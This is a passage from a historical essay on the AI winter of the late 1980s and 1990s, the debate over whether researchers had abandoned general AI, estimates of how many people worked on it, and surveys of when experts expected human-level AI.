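Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store a company's records in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas that some people doubted. University and company laboratories built impressive prototypes of both, and startups then sold them. Database companies such as Oracle became enormous, while most expert system companies disappeared, so overexcited investors and inexperienced founders cannot be the whole explanation. Haigh argues that most customers never developed the skills to use expert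 systems well, and the numbers from DEC support him. Senator points out that database systems later added rule processing.

Some of the decline was a change of name. At the 1984 panel, a man from one of the largest American companies said his four-person AI group was already trying to drop the term "AI" and say "knowledge systems" rather than "expert systems". According to Senator, later substitutes besides "business logic" included "decision support" and "machine intelligence".

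University researchers also lost money, though neither Haigh nor Senator gives a total. Haigh says AI grants became harder to get. Senator says research funding in the late 1980s and early 1990s tended to go to specific subjects, such as image understanding, language and planning, instead of "more general approaches to AI". If Senator is right, general AI lost more than the field as a whole did.

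### How deep was the slump?

The fall in conference attendance between 1986 and 1999 overstates the change in research. Buchanan (2005), in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI*, recalls that the expert systems boom raised attendance at the national conference enough to bring in substantial income. The conference's trade shows also grew, and many visitors presumably came to buy or sell. When the market collapsed, they had no reason to return, regardless of how research was going.

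Researchers were excited in 1986 too. AAAI (1986) received 817 papers for that year's conference, about twice as many as for the previous one in 1984, and accepted 187. The organizers rejected papers that only applied existing technology, so trade shows do not explain the increase.

The low point in attendance around 1999 is also less clear than it looks, because researchers were moving to specialized meetings. A data mining conference that AAAI had sponsored since 1995 became independent in 1999. By the early 2010s, when total attendance had recovered, the field had about a dozen important conferences, up from two. A count that missed some of the new ones would overstate the fall.

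Senator's figures for another AAAI conference suggest an earlier low point. From 1989, it accepted only papers about AI programs in actual use. It published 30 in the first year, 16 each in 1993 and 1994, and 18 in 1996. The numbers are small, and the organizers may have become stricter, but the figures suggest that applied AI had stopped shrinking by the mid-1990s.

In Google's collection of books, "expert systems" was as common as "artificial intelligence" in the late 1980s, and both then became much rarer. By 2010 "artificial intelligence" appeared less than a third as often as at its peak and was still declining, even though conference attendance had been rising for about a decade. The most likely explanation is that people were doing the work under other names, including "machine learning", the usual label for the revived research on neural networks. As in the 1970s, the counts reflect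 the popularity of the term, not how much research was being done.

No AI researcher won a Turing Award from 1995 to 2010. Haigh treats this as part of the winter, but the award is a poor guide to when the winter began or ended. The earlier gap between AI winners, from 1975 to 1994, includes the whole boom. Feigenbaum shared the 1994 award, after the market for expert systems had collapsed. Judea Pearl, who won in 2011, had published his main book on probabilistic reasoning in 1988, as the slump was beginning. At most, the later gap shows that the computer scientists on the prize committees thought other fields had achieved more.

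The teaching of AI grew. ACM's model curriculum treated AI as an optional advanced course in 1968, but by 1991 it recommended some AI and robotics for all computer science students. The recommendation covered only nine lecture hours, and universities did not have to follow it. Haigh has seen no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that many established professors left for other areas, though professors with permanent jobs could wait for better times more easily than students who needed grants. When he was a student at the University of Manchester in the early 1990s, it had four AI faculty members, a group of postdoctoral researchers and funded doctoral students.

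Publications also grew, at least from the mid-1990s. AI Index (2017), a report by a Stanford-based project that tracks the field, found that the annual number of AI papers had risen more than ninefold since 1996, compared with sixfold for computer science as a whole, so AI's share grew by about half. Enrollment in Stanford's introductory AI course rose elevenfold over the same period. But these figures start ten years after the 1986 peak, so they cannot show how far activity had fallen by then, and some of the growth came from the boom of the 2010s.

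This account mainly covers the United States and Britain. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, while American researchers struggled to get grants. Haigh cites this as a reason to doubt that the slump was worldwide, and thinks historians will have to reassess a story they have told almost entirely about English-speaking countries.

### When did it end?

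Popular accounts usually start the AI winter in 1987, when the Lisp machine market collapsed, but they end it anywhere from 1993 to 2000. Senator dates it from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. Haigh says it lasted two decades, until about 2010.

The writers give different dates mostly because they are measuring different things. An end in 1993 fits the AI industry and its government sponsors, because by then the worst business failures were over, the Fifth Generation project had closed and Strategic Computing was finishing. Senator's date also takes account of new work in the 1990s on programs that learned from data. Haigh relies on conference attendance, printed mentions and awards, which took much longer to recover.

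The length of the winter also depends on whether the term means a period when activity is falling or one when it is below its old level. Attendance stopped falling around 1999 but did not return to its 1986 level until the early 2010s. By that measure, people complaining about general AI in 2000 were doing so near the bottom of the slump. That year may not have felt like winter to people working on data mining or speech recognition, since those fields had new customers and a growing supply of data. A researcher who wanted to build general AI had no product to sell and, if Senator is right about funding, little chance of a grant.

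## Who said that almost nobody was working on general AI, and were they right?

By 2000 people had been complaining for about ten years that AI had given up on general intelligence. Rodney Brooks said so in 1991, Marvin Minsky said so repeatedly, and the first AGI book opens with one of Minsky's remarks. Most of these critics had their own ideas about how to build a thinking machine, and they tended not to count people taking other approaches.

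### The complaints and their dates

Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, wrote in a 1991 paper that "no one talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more" and that he saw "a retreat into specialized subproblems". *Intelligence without Representation*, a later historical article with the same main title as Brooks's paper, quotes the passage. Brooks wrote that some "dreamers" in the field still felt that the pieces would one day fit together. He disagreed, because he thought people understood human-level intelligence too poorly to divide it into the right pieces. For example, a laboratory might spend ten years on a program that names every object in a photograph, and then find that a robot crossing a room needs its cameras to provide quite different information.

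"No one" was an exaggeration. In 1991 Doug Lenat's staff were still typing commonsense knowledge into Cyc, and Allen Newell, one of AI's founders, was working on Soar, a program based on a single theory of the whole mind. Brooks himself soon started Cog, a humanoid robot that was supposed to develop its abilities through contact with people and objects.

Minsky's best-known statement is usually misdated. Goertzel and Pennachin's preface to the AGI book begins by quoting him: "Only a small community has concentrated on general intelligence." They date the quotation to 2000 and cite an interview in *HAL's Legacy*, a collection about the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. But a review of the book, Danny Reviews' *HAL's Legacy* (1997), appeared in January 1997, so Minsky was speaking before Deep Blue beat Kasparov that May and before attendance at AI conferences reached its low point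 around 1999. In the next sentence he says that "no one has tried to make a thinking machine", which is hard to reconcile with the small community he has just mentioned.

David Stork, who edited the collection, summarized Minsky's reasoning in an introduction that later reappeared online as *HAL Origins*. Minsky thought AI's good early progress had made researchers overconfident, so they moved on to practical problems such as chess and speech recognition before anyone understood the general principles behind learning, reasoning and creativity. He expected this to produce a growing collection of "dumb experts".

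Minsky had been making similar remarks for years. In Edge's *Smart Machines*, he recalled that theoretical progress had begun to slow in the late 1970s, just as applications were spreading, and that each expert system was useful for only one job. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, the journalist John Horgan describes a 1993 interview in which Minsky blamed the field's problems on an "investment principle", by which people keep doing what they have learned to do well instead of looking for new solutions. Neither overconfidence nor the investment principle involves a shortage of money, so if Minsky was right, well-funded researchers would have drifted into narrow AI too.

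Minsky made the complaint most angrily in a 2003 speech at Boston University, where he said that "AI has been brain-dead since the 1970s," according to Wired News' *AI Founder Blasts Modern Research* (2003). He called "stupid little robots" the worst fad and complained that graduate students were wasting three years soldering and repairing them instead of making them smart. Brooks had made much the same complaint about the field, but he thought robots were the way to fix it.

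Davies, an AI researcher who considered Minsky a hero, argued in *AI is not brain dead, but perhaps it's mentally handicapped* that Minsky was partly right. He agreed that the field had become preoccupied with small problems, and that researchers often could not explain how their findings fitted into any general theory. But he thought it was unfair to dismiss the years of work behind the speech recognition that credit card companies used on the phone. He also defended research on perception, which had made some progress on a problem much harder than it looked. One practical obstacle, he pointed out, was that anyone building a complete system had to borrow parts from other people, and colleagues then asked what the builder had contributed.

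Pennachin and Goertzel wrote most of their introduction to the AGI book in 2002 and 2003. They said that "not many AI researchers" still dealt directly with general intelligence, and that the work had a slightly bad reputation, as if it were an attempt to build a perpetual motion machine. They blamed this partly on the failure of the Fifth Generation project, which they said had taught researchers that trying to combine everything in one system was a mistake. Pennachin and Goertzel thought the mistake was doing it without a theory of the mind. They named nobody who had compared general AI to perpetual motion, so the remark is better evidence of how they felt their colleagues saw them than of what those colleagues thought.

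Nils Nilsson had less to gain from complaining. He was an emeritus professor at Stanford and a former president of AAAI, and he had worked on Shakey, an early robot that planned its own actions, and on an expert system for geologists. His article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* appeared in AAAI's *AI Magazine* in 2005. He proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation, with the employment test. Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* quotes his suggestion that researchers could measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that AI programs can do. His lecture slides list jobs such as receptionist, housekeeping cleaner, financial examiner and computer programmer. *What is AGI?* (2013), from MIRI, an institute that studies advanced AI, describes the employment test as even more demanding than a test Goertzel later suggested,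 in which a robot would have to enroll at a university, take classes and get a degree.

A thousand programs that each did one job would score as well on the employment test as a single machine that had learned all thousand. On its own, the test would therefore measure how much work AI had automated, with little indication of whether any of it was general. Nilsson seems to have been aware of this, because he argued explicitly against reaching the goal with "special-purpose systems". Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, quote his alternative, which was to start with a system that has a minimal (though still extensive) set of built-in abilities, including the ability to learn, and then teach it the rest.

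### Would the pieces add up?

Many AI researchers would have denied that they had abandoned general AI. They thought the way to get there was to solve separate problems. In their view, people working on vision, planning and language were each building a part of it, and this was more valuable than producing a grand design that didn't work.

AI researchers had good reasons for preferring narrower problems. Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson, in *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, quote the 2010 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, which approves of researchers building on existing theories, supporting their claims with theorems or experiments, and showing relevance "to real-world applications rather than toy examples". Lighthill had complained in 1972 about robots that operated among colored blocks and did nothing useful. By the 1990s the field had largely dealt with that complaint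 by working on narrower problems.

Supporters of this approach still had to explain how to put the parts together. Ronald Brachman, another former president of AAAI, addressed this in *(AA)AI: More than the Sum of Its Parts*. Wang cites the paper as the main argument for a "hybrid" route to general AI, in which researchers develop each ability with whatever technique suits it, then connect the abilities. Wang notes that it is difficult to make them compatible. An "integrated" approach starts with an overall design and builds each part to fit it. A "unified" approach, which Wang's own system NARS takes, extends a single technique until it covers everything.

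Pennachin and Goertzel accepted that solving subproblems helps "to a certain extent", but they objected that the best way to build one ability in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it as part of a whole mind. Dictation software is an example. Jelinek's word-counting method could choose "tea" over "key" without knowing that tea is a drink, but a household robot that hears "I'd like a cup of tea" needs to know this. A table of word counts wouldn't supply that knowledge, so the robot's designers would have to add it from somewhere else and find a way to attach it to the words.

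Wang and his colleagues made a more radical argument. Mainstream AI, they wrote, starts by defining a problem as a function from inputs to correct outputs, then looks for an algorithm that computes it. The algorithm handles the same input the same way every time, whereas how people tackle a problem depends on their situation and what they have learned since the last time. Researchers had begun to study learning from a continuous stream of data, learning from one example and transferring knowledge between tasks, but they treated these as separate topics. Wang and his colleagues thought they were aspects of a single process, and that separating them made general AI harder to achieve. Theirs is a position paper with no experiments, so it gives reasons to try another approach but doesn't show that it works.

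The evidence available in 2000 did not settle the argument. Companies had built many expert systems in the 1980s, and these had not led to anything general, which counts against the mainstream view. But the General Problem Solver, the Fifth Generation project and Cyc had all aimed at generality from the start, and they had not achieved it either.

Later events did not fully fit either side's view. Wang acknowledges in his overview, which he has kept up to date, that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, show "astonishing capability in many domains". These models learn by predicting the next word in a text, so they are descended from the statistical models used for dictation, a narrow problem that Minsky considered a distraction. But nobody built them by connecting a finished vision program to a finished planner, the way the "dreamers" Brooks described had expected.

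### Eight objections to working on general AI

The AGI community held its first workshop in Washington, DC, on May 20 and 21, 2006. Wang and Goertzel (2006), in *Aspects of Artificial General Intelligence*, introduced the proceedings and responded to eight common objections:

- General AI is impossible.
- General intelligence does not exist.
- A system built for one purpose will always work better than a general one.
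- Current AI already includes general AI.
- It is too early to work on it.
- It is nothing but hype.
- The research is not fruitful.
- It is dangerous.

No one person could consistently hold all of these views. If general AI is impossible, for instance, it is hard to see how it could be dangerous. The list shows how many reasons a researcher might have for not working on general AI. Members of the AGI group also discussed most of these points elsewhere, and some of their answers are much better than others.

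Pennachin and Goertzel had good reason to reject the claim that general AI is impossible. They pointed out that well-established laws of physics rule out perpetual motion, while no known law rules out a thinking machine. Human brains are physical objects that think, so anyone who says a machine cannot think has to identify what brains have that machines must lack. This argument does not show that anyone in 2006 knew how to build general AI, but the objection was about whether it could be built at all.

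A special-purpose system will usually beat a general one at its own task. The AGI group did not dispute this, but argued that the special-purpose system is no use for anything else. Adams and colleagues give the example of Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011. To use the same technology for insurance or call-center work, people would have to reprogram much of it and score new data by hand, which they compare to performing brain surgery on an employee before every new assignment. Pennachin and Goertzel also expected a general system to be especially efficient in some areas, as people are. The advantage of special-purpose systems is a good reason to use them for single tasks such as playing chess, but it is no reason to avoid research on general AI.

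The claim that there is no such thing as general intelligence is harder to answer. Many psychologists doubt that IQ tests measure a single general ability, and Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences divides human ability into several kinds, such as linguistic, musical and social. Pennachin and Goertzel called human intelligence general "in principle", because we can work through unfamiliar problems slowly with tools such as mathematics. Wang and Goertzel's definition requires only the potential to solve any problem after suitable experience. Under that definition, general intelligence is a sensible idea but hard to test, because the designer of a system that fails can always say that it has not had the right experience yet.

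One member of the group, Marcus Hutter, gave general intelligence an exact mathematical definition. His AIXI is a theoretical agent that predicts its surroundings by considering every computer program that could have produced what it has observed, and then chooses the actions with the best expected results. No computer can run AIXI, because the calculation can never be completed, and Wang rejects it as a description of what a real system with limited time and knowledge should do. The AGI researchers agreed that intelligence could be general, but they had no shared definition of "general".

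Whether AI at the time already included general AI depends on whether one looks at techniques or aims. Wang accepts that AGI projects use neural networks, logic, learning algorithms and other methods that mainstream researchers also study, but he says that using them in a general-purpose system leads to very different design decisions. Dictation software supports his point. Still, his answer was less secure than it looked, because a technique developed for a narrow purpose could turn out to be general, as happened with next-word prediction.

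The group had no strong answer to the claim that it was too early. Pennachin and Goertzel admitted that none of the approaches in their book had been "terribly successful yet", and that most of the projects were in early development or still being designed. Wang dates the next major advance to about 2012, when deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, began to produce impressive results. The large companies that later described their results as steps toward AGI used deep learning or combinations of existing techniques, and none of them got those results with the designs in the 2006 book. People who had said in 2006 that the field lacked the right tools could reasonably think they had been right. But researchers can rarely tell which tools they lack until somebody tries.

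The complaint that general AI research had not been fruitful was fair. According to the editors, several of the systems in the book had been useful in specialized areas, but that made them successful narrow AI. Still, the lack of results was a partly circular reason for not doing the research. If only a few dozen people work on a very hard problem, they are unlikely to solve it quickly, and the lack of results discourages others from joining them.

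Calling the book "nothing but hype" was unfair. Its editors told readers that a good percentage of its authors had to be "significantly wrong on significant points", because their designs contradicted one another. They also called researchers' intuitions about their own projects "highly chancy". People selling a product do not usually talk like that, although in the same introduction the editors gave their own system an "excellent chance" of succeeding.

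Their weakest answer was about danger. Wang acknowledges that general AI could change humanity's fate for better or worse. He says most AGI researchers think, on the available evidence, that it will do more good than harm, and he concludes that research should speed up so that people can solve the open problems. But the majority opinion among people who chose to build something is not good evidence that it is safe, and faster research leaves less time to find out whether it is. More research on building the machines also would not have addressed the arms race that Gubrud feared.

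### Three ways of counting

The claim that almost nobody was working on general AI is hard to check because it is unclear whom to count.

The strictest definition includes only people who said they were working on AGI. The first AGI book had 12 chapters but only about a dozen authors, since its editors wrote two chapters and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who worked on mathematical theories of general learning machines, wrote another two. Around 40 researchers attended the 2006 workshop. Some may only have been curious, and some people who worked on AGI must not have attended, but 40 is a reasonable estimate of the group's size.

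Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977. If a main conference in the mid-2000s was about that size, which is a rough assumption, the 40 people at the AGI workshop would have equaled 4% of its attendance. Their share of the field was lower still, because many AI researchers did not attend any given conference. SIGART had 3,500 members in 1978, and 40 people would have been about 1% of that membership.

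A broader definition also includes people building cognitive architectures and a few similarly ambitious projects. Cognitive architectures are designs meant to combine memory, reasoning, learning and perception in one system. Soar, one such architecture, treats every task as a search through possible steps toward a goal. When it gets stuck, it sets a smaller goal. After reaching that goal, it saves the result as a new rule so that it won't get stuck in the same place again. ACT-R, another architecture, began as a theory of human thinking. Researchers use it to model people doing particular tasks, such as memorizing a list or controlling aircraft, and compare the results with how people actually perform.

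In a 2007 version of his overview, Wang listed 13 active projects that he considered clearly aimed at general AI. They included Soar, ACT-R, Cyc and Brooks's Cog. Only four of the 13 (NARS, Hutter's AIXI, Goertzel's Novamente and Hugo de Garis's CAM-Brain) had chapters about them in the first AGI book. Suppose that each of the other nine had between 10 and 20 people working on it. That is a guess, and probably too low for Cyc, which employed a large staff to enter knowledge. The total is then

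40 + (9 × 10) = 130 to 40 + (9 × 20) = 220.

This counts a few people twice because they also went to the workshop, but it leaves out any project not on Wang's list.

Even the AGI group disagreed about whether to count the people working on Soar, ACT-R and Cyc. Pennachin and Goertzel thought Soar had once seemed to be aiming at human-level AI but had "retreated" into a tool for testing theories about limited areas of thought. They described ACT-R as excellent for modeling fairly simple tasks, and said Cyc had moved away from pure AGI soon after it began. Wang included all three a few years later. Including or excluding them changes the total far more than any uncertainty about who attended the workshop.

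The broadest definition also includes researchers developing general learning methods, such as neural networks, whether or not they wanted to build a general machine. Nobody kept a list of them. If they were a quarter of the audience at a conference of 1,000, which is another guess, they would add 250 to the count.

| Who counts as working on general AI | Approximate number | Compared with a conference of 1,000 |
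|---|---|---|
| People who called their work AGI | 40 | 4% |
| These, plus cognitive architectures and similar projects | 130–220 | 13–22% |
| These, plus researchers on general learning methods | 380–470 | 38–47% |

The percentages overstate the share of the whole field, because the first two rows compare a worldwide count of people with attendance at a single conference. Still, the answer varies about tenfold depending on the definition, and better attendance records would do little to narrow that range.

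The critics were talking about what researchers were trying to do. Minsky said that few people had "concentrated on general intelligence", and Pennachin and Goertzel said that few were "directly concerned" with it. The team that built the check reader would not have counted as working on general AI in this sense, however general its learning method turned out to be. These statements were right under either of the first two definitions, since even 220 people would have been a small minority in a field of thousands. The claim that "no one" was working on general AI was wrong under every definition. The third definition is more useful for working out how much research in 2000 later contributed to general AI.

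### Renewed calls for general AI, 2004 to 2007

The complaints were going out of date when the AGI book appeared. Goertzel and Pennachin wrote in the preface that academic interest had increased significantly during the three years they worked on the book, and that there had been several small workshops with titles about "Human-Level Intelligence". Wang dates the change to roughly 2004 to 2007 and says the subject became "less taboo (though still far from popular)".

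Senior researchers had occasion to compare the field with its original ambitions when AAAI turned 25 in 2004, and again in 2006, 50 years after the Dartmouth workshop. AI Magazine's 25th anniversary issue included Nilsson's article on the employment test and Cohen's *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (2005). Cohen looked for better goals than the Turing test and remarked that no one in AI claimed to cover such a wide range of human intelligence. Brooks had said something similar in 1991, but Cohen was writing from inside the mainstream, in the field's own magazine.

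About a year later, Nilsson, in *Routes to the Summit*, compared general AI to an unclimbed mountain. Early climbers made quick progress and expected to reach the top soon. When the route got steeper, they stopped to improve their equipment. The new equipment, such as Bayesian networks and reinforcement learning, was so useful that many of them took it down into "green valleys" to work on problems in biology, business and defense. This account is friendlier than Minsky's, because in it people left when their methods worked, and anyone who wanted to go back up could still use those methods. Nilsson believed that the remaining climbers were now "re-focusing on their original goal", and he counted a driverless Volkswagen's 132-mile trip through the desert as a difficult stretch completed.

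Several books for a wider audience came out in the same few years, including Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005 and Minsky's *The Emotion Machine* in 2006. Jeff Hawkins's *On Intelligence* presented a theory of the brain that led to one of the 13 projects on Wang's list.

It is less clear that many people changed what they were working on. Nilsson had retired from his professorship, and Minsky turned 79 in 2006. They were free to recommend a 50-year effort, but they were unlikely to set up large laboratories and fill them with students. Most of the 13 projects on Wang's list had begun before 2004, so those were not a response to the new calls.

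The AGI group started its own annual conference in 2008 and a journal in 2009 because, as Wang explains, most AI researchers still did not share its view of the field. But the two groups were in contact. John Laird, one of the developers of Soar, helped organize two workshops on how to measure progress toward human-level AI, in late 2008 and early 2009. The workshops contributed to a meeting at the University of Tennessee in October 2009, where AGI researchers tried to agree on a series of milestones. Adams and colleagues published the results in AI Magazine in 2012. By then they were describing the past more generously than Minsky had, writing that "a steady stream of AI researchers" had pursued general AI since the 1950s.

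## How soon did researchers expect human-level AI, and why did most think it distant?

Nobody seems to have surveyed AI researchers around 2000 about when they expected human-level AI. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list that the research group has kept adding to, has 20 entries, with none between 1972 and 2005. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, found none from those years either. Judging by the surveys before and after, a typical researcher in 2000 would probably have said 40 years or more.

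### Surveys before and after 2000

Michie's *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. They estimated how many years it would take to build a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". According to Muehlhauser, 27% said 20 years or less, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. But respondents seem to have had only five answers to choose from, and AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* suggests that people who would have said 35 years may have rounded up to 50. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself.

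The 2005 survey is the closest to 2000, but few of its respondents worked in AI. William Bainbridge questioned 26 contributors to reports on nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science. He asked them when people would have the knowledge and computing power to build machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain". Their median answer was 2085, according to AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey*.

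In 2006 the audience at AI@50, the Dartmouth anniversary meeting, voted on the earliest date that machines would simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the results, which came from the organizers. Of 123 votes, 41% were for more than 50 years and another 41% for never. The audience included every surviving member of the 1956 workshop, but AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* cites Muehlhauser's warning that many of the voters were probably students, and that some may have thought the question was partly about consciousness.

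Another question from the same day supports the second warning. The question was when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought on a machine. 49% chose 50 years or less, compared with 19% on the first question, and 21% chose never. Fewer people voted (89), but the wording clearly made a large difference.

Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, surveyed 21 people at the 2009 AGI conference, 17 of whom were doing AI research. The respondents' median dates for a machine that could pass the Turing test were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, when respondents pointed out that "Turing test" has several meanings, the organizers told them to assume an hour-long conversation, because a chatbot might pass a five-minute test by trickery.

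The same people considered what would happen if AGI research received $100 billion a year, and changed their estimated dates by only a few years. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable researchers. Some expected so much money to slow the work down, because scholars would turn to "making money and administration". The respondents stood to gain from more funding, so these doubts were probably sincere. But several recommended modest grants to groups with different approaches, so their answers don't contradict the complaint that small general AI projects could not get ordinary funding.

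Müller and Bostrom's survey, conducted in 2012 and 2013, was the largest of these to ask for probabilities. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that could do most people's jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They sent the survey to 549 people in four groups, and 170 replied.

| Year | Who answered | Response rate | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 computer scientists | Unknown | 2022 |
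| 2005 | 26 technology experts | Unknown | 2085 |
| 2006 | AI@50 audience (123 votes) | Unknown | After 2056 |
| 2009 | 21 AGI conference attendees | Unknown | 2040 |
| 2012 | 43 attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 49% | 2048 |
| 2012 | 72 AGI conference attendees | 65% | 2040 |
| 2013 | 26 members of the Greek AI association | 10% | 2050 |
| 2013 | 29 of the 100 most cited AI authors | 29% | 2050 |

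The dates from 2009 onward are for a 50% chance of human-level AI. People usually quote Müller and Bostrom's overall median of 2040, but AGI conference attendees gave 42% of the responses, and the other groups' medians were 8 to 10 years later.

### How much depends on who answers?

AI Impacts expects AGI researchers to lean toward early dates, because people who expect general AI soon are more likely to work on it and people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. But AGI researchers also know the most about the subject. In AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey*, nearly half of 60 people who had attended the 2011 AGI conference expected AGI before 2030. At AI@50, only 7% of the votes were for 25 years or less, meaning by 2031. Some of this gap comes from the wording, since the AI@50 question was about simulating every aspect of human intelligence, which is a harder goal than AGI.

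Of the 100 most cited authors surveyed, 29 replied. About 15 of them gave 2050 or earlier as the date by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving. The share of all 100 who held that view could be anywhere from about 15% to 86%, depending on what the other 71 thought. The 29 may have been typical, but there is no way to tell from the survey.

Mainstream researchers expected a long wait even after deep learning had begun to succeed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed 352 machine learning researchers, whose estimate was a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at every task within 45 years. Researchers in 2000 had much weaker programs and were probably no more optimistic.

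### Were the early forecasts as bad as people remember?

Researchers were doubtful partly because AI's founders had been badly wrong. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1960 he said that within 20 years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do".

Muehlhauser checked the original texts and thinks people exaggerate how bad the forecasts were. In the passage around the 1960 prediction, Simon expected people to keep many jobs, including work on rough ground and face-to-face services. He based this on comparative advantage, the principle that people should do the work in which machines' lead over them is smallest. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI.

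This defense is only partly convincing. Comparative advantage applies even if machines are better at everything, so Simon could have expected both human-level machines and human jobs. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, quotes a blunter passage from the same year, where Simon wrote that the technology to replace people in every function in organizations was "much less than 25 years" away.

Muehlhauser has a better case about Marvin Minsky. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in "from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, and the article had other errors. It called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that the robot Shakey could travel around the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. But Minsky had written in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved"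 within a generation, so he had been very optimistic even if the *Life* quotation is wrong.

Other experts were more cautious. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a participant in the Dartmouth workshop, thought in 1963 that the problem of machines smarter than people was "a long way in the future". When Minsky bet in 1961 that a computer of the day could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, John Pierce, who later chaired ALPAC, replied, "how long do we have to wait?" In April 1972 John McCarthy estimated that human-level AI was anywhere from five to 500 years away, because researchers had not yet made the fundamental discoveries it required.

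Most early papers on AI gave no dates. Of the 65 published forecasts Muehlhauser examined, 46 came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close group of futurists in the 1990s, and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Only three were made between 1971 and 1992. The famous failed forecasts therefore reflect what a few confident people believed and are weaker evidence about the field as a whole.

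The failures were a good reason to distrust anyone in 2000 who promised human-level AI by 2010, but they were less useful for estimating when it would arrive. Simon's chess prediction, for example, was almost 30 years overdue when Deep Blue won.

### Common sense and search

A more specific obstacle was that programs lacked common sense. Terry Winograd, who wrote a well-known language program around 1970, illustrated the problem with two sentences about a city council that refuses some women a permit to demonstrate. The council refuses because "they feared violence" in one sentence and because "they advocated revolution" in the other. Most readers take "they" to mean the council in the first and the women in the second, although the grammar is identical. Michie thought that working this out took knowledge "reaching into almost every corner of social and political life". By 2000, nobody had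 found a practical way to give a program that much knowledge.

Another obstacle was the combinatorial explosion, which Lighthill had stressed. Michie called it the "natural enemy" of AI researchers and gave a puzzle of McCarthy's as an example. The task is to decide whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighboring squares, can cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners are removed from a checkerboard. A program that tries one arrangement after another faces an enormous search, which becomes hopeless on a larger board. A person may notice that opposite corners are the same color, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each color, so the dominoes cannot cover the board.

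Theorists made this worry more precise in the 1970s by showing that many standard AI problems, such as planning, were at least as hard as a class of problems called NP-complete. With every known method that solves all cases of such a problem, the time needed grows explosively as the cases get larger. This gave researchers a good reason to stop looking for a perfect general method. It was a weaker argument against human-level AI, because people can't solve the hardest cases either. They use shortcuts and good guesses, and a machine could do the same if somebody found a way for it to learn them.

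### The hardware argument and the 2002 bet

The optimists took weak hardware as the explanation for AI's failures so far. Hans Moravec started with the retina, a patch of nerve tissue at the back of the eye whose work computer vision programs could partly reproduce. He estimated that matching it took about a billion calculations a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he multiplied:

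10⁹ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ calculations a second.

A good home computer in 2000 could do about 10⁹ operations per second. Closing the 100,000-fold gap with the brain would take about 17 doublings, or about 25 years at one doubling every 18 months. This fits Moravec's forecast that computer hardware would match the brain in the 2020s. He thought earlier researchers had been trying to get human behavior out of machines about as powerful as an insect's brain.

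The estimate could easily have been wrong by a factor of 100, but that would have shifted the date by only ten years. The bigger weakness was that it covered only hardware. Ray Kurzweil's answer was that brain scanning would improve as quickly as computers, so engineers could copy the brain's methods instead of inventing their own. He predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029.

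In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet Ray Kurzweil $20,000 that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, with the winnings going to charity. Kapor argued that people learn from having bodies and emotions, and that much of what they know is never written down, so a machine could not learn it by reading. Kurzweil based his case on his forecasts for hardware and brain scanning.

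The bet's terms are stricter than those of most Turing tests. Three judges each spend two hours in typed conversation with the computer and with each of three people. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human and rank at least as high for humanness as two of the three people. Kapor and Kurzweil were therefore betting on something close to general AI, since a judge with two hours could teach the machine a new game or go back to something it said earlier.

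### Could a machine think at all?

Some critics thought human-level AI was impossible in principle. Muehlhauser describes one of the first, the librarian Mortimer Taube, who argued in 1961 that a machine following rules could not match a mind. Taube relied on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of formal rules powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The physicist Roger Penrose gave a more sophisticated version of this argument in 1989, so it was still current around 2000. Muehlhauser replies to Taube that a human brain functions intelligently without violating Gödel's theorem, so it is unclear why a machine couldn't.

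The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a better argument in his 1965 report "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence." He held that skilled people mostly respond to a whole situation rather than work through explicit rules. A driver, for instance, slows down on a wet bend without calculating anything. Many AI researchers dismissed him, but Muehlhauser read the report expecting it to be weak and concluded that Dreyfus was largely right about the AI of the 1960s.

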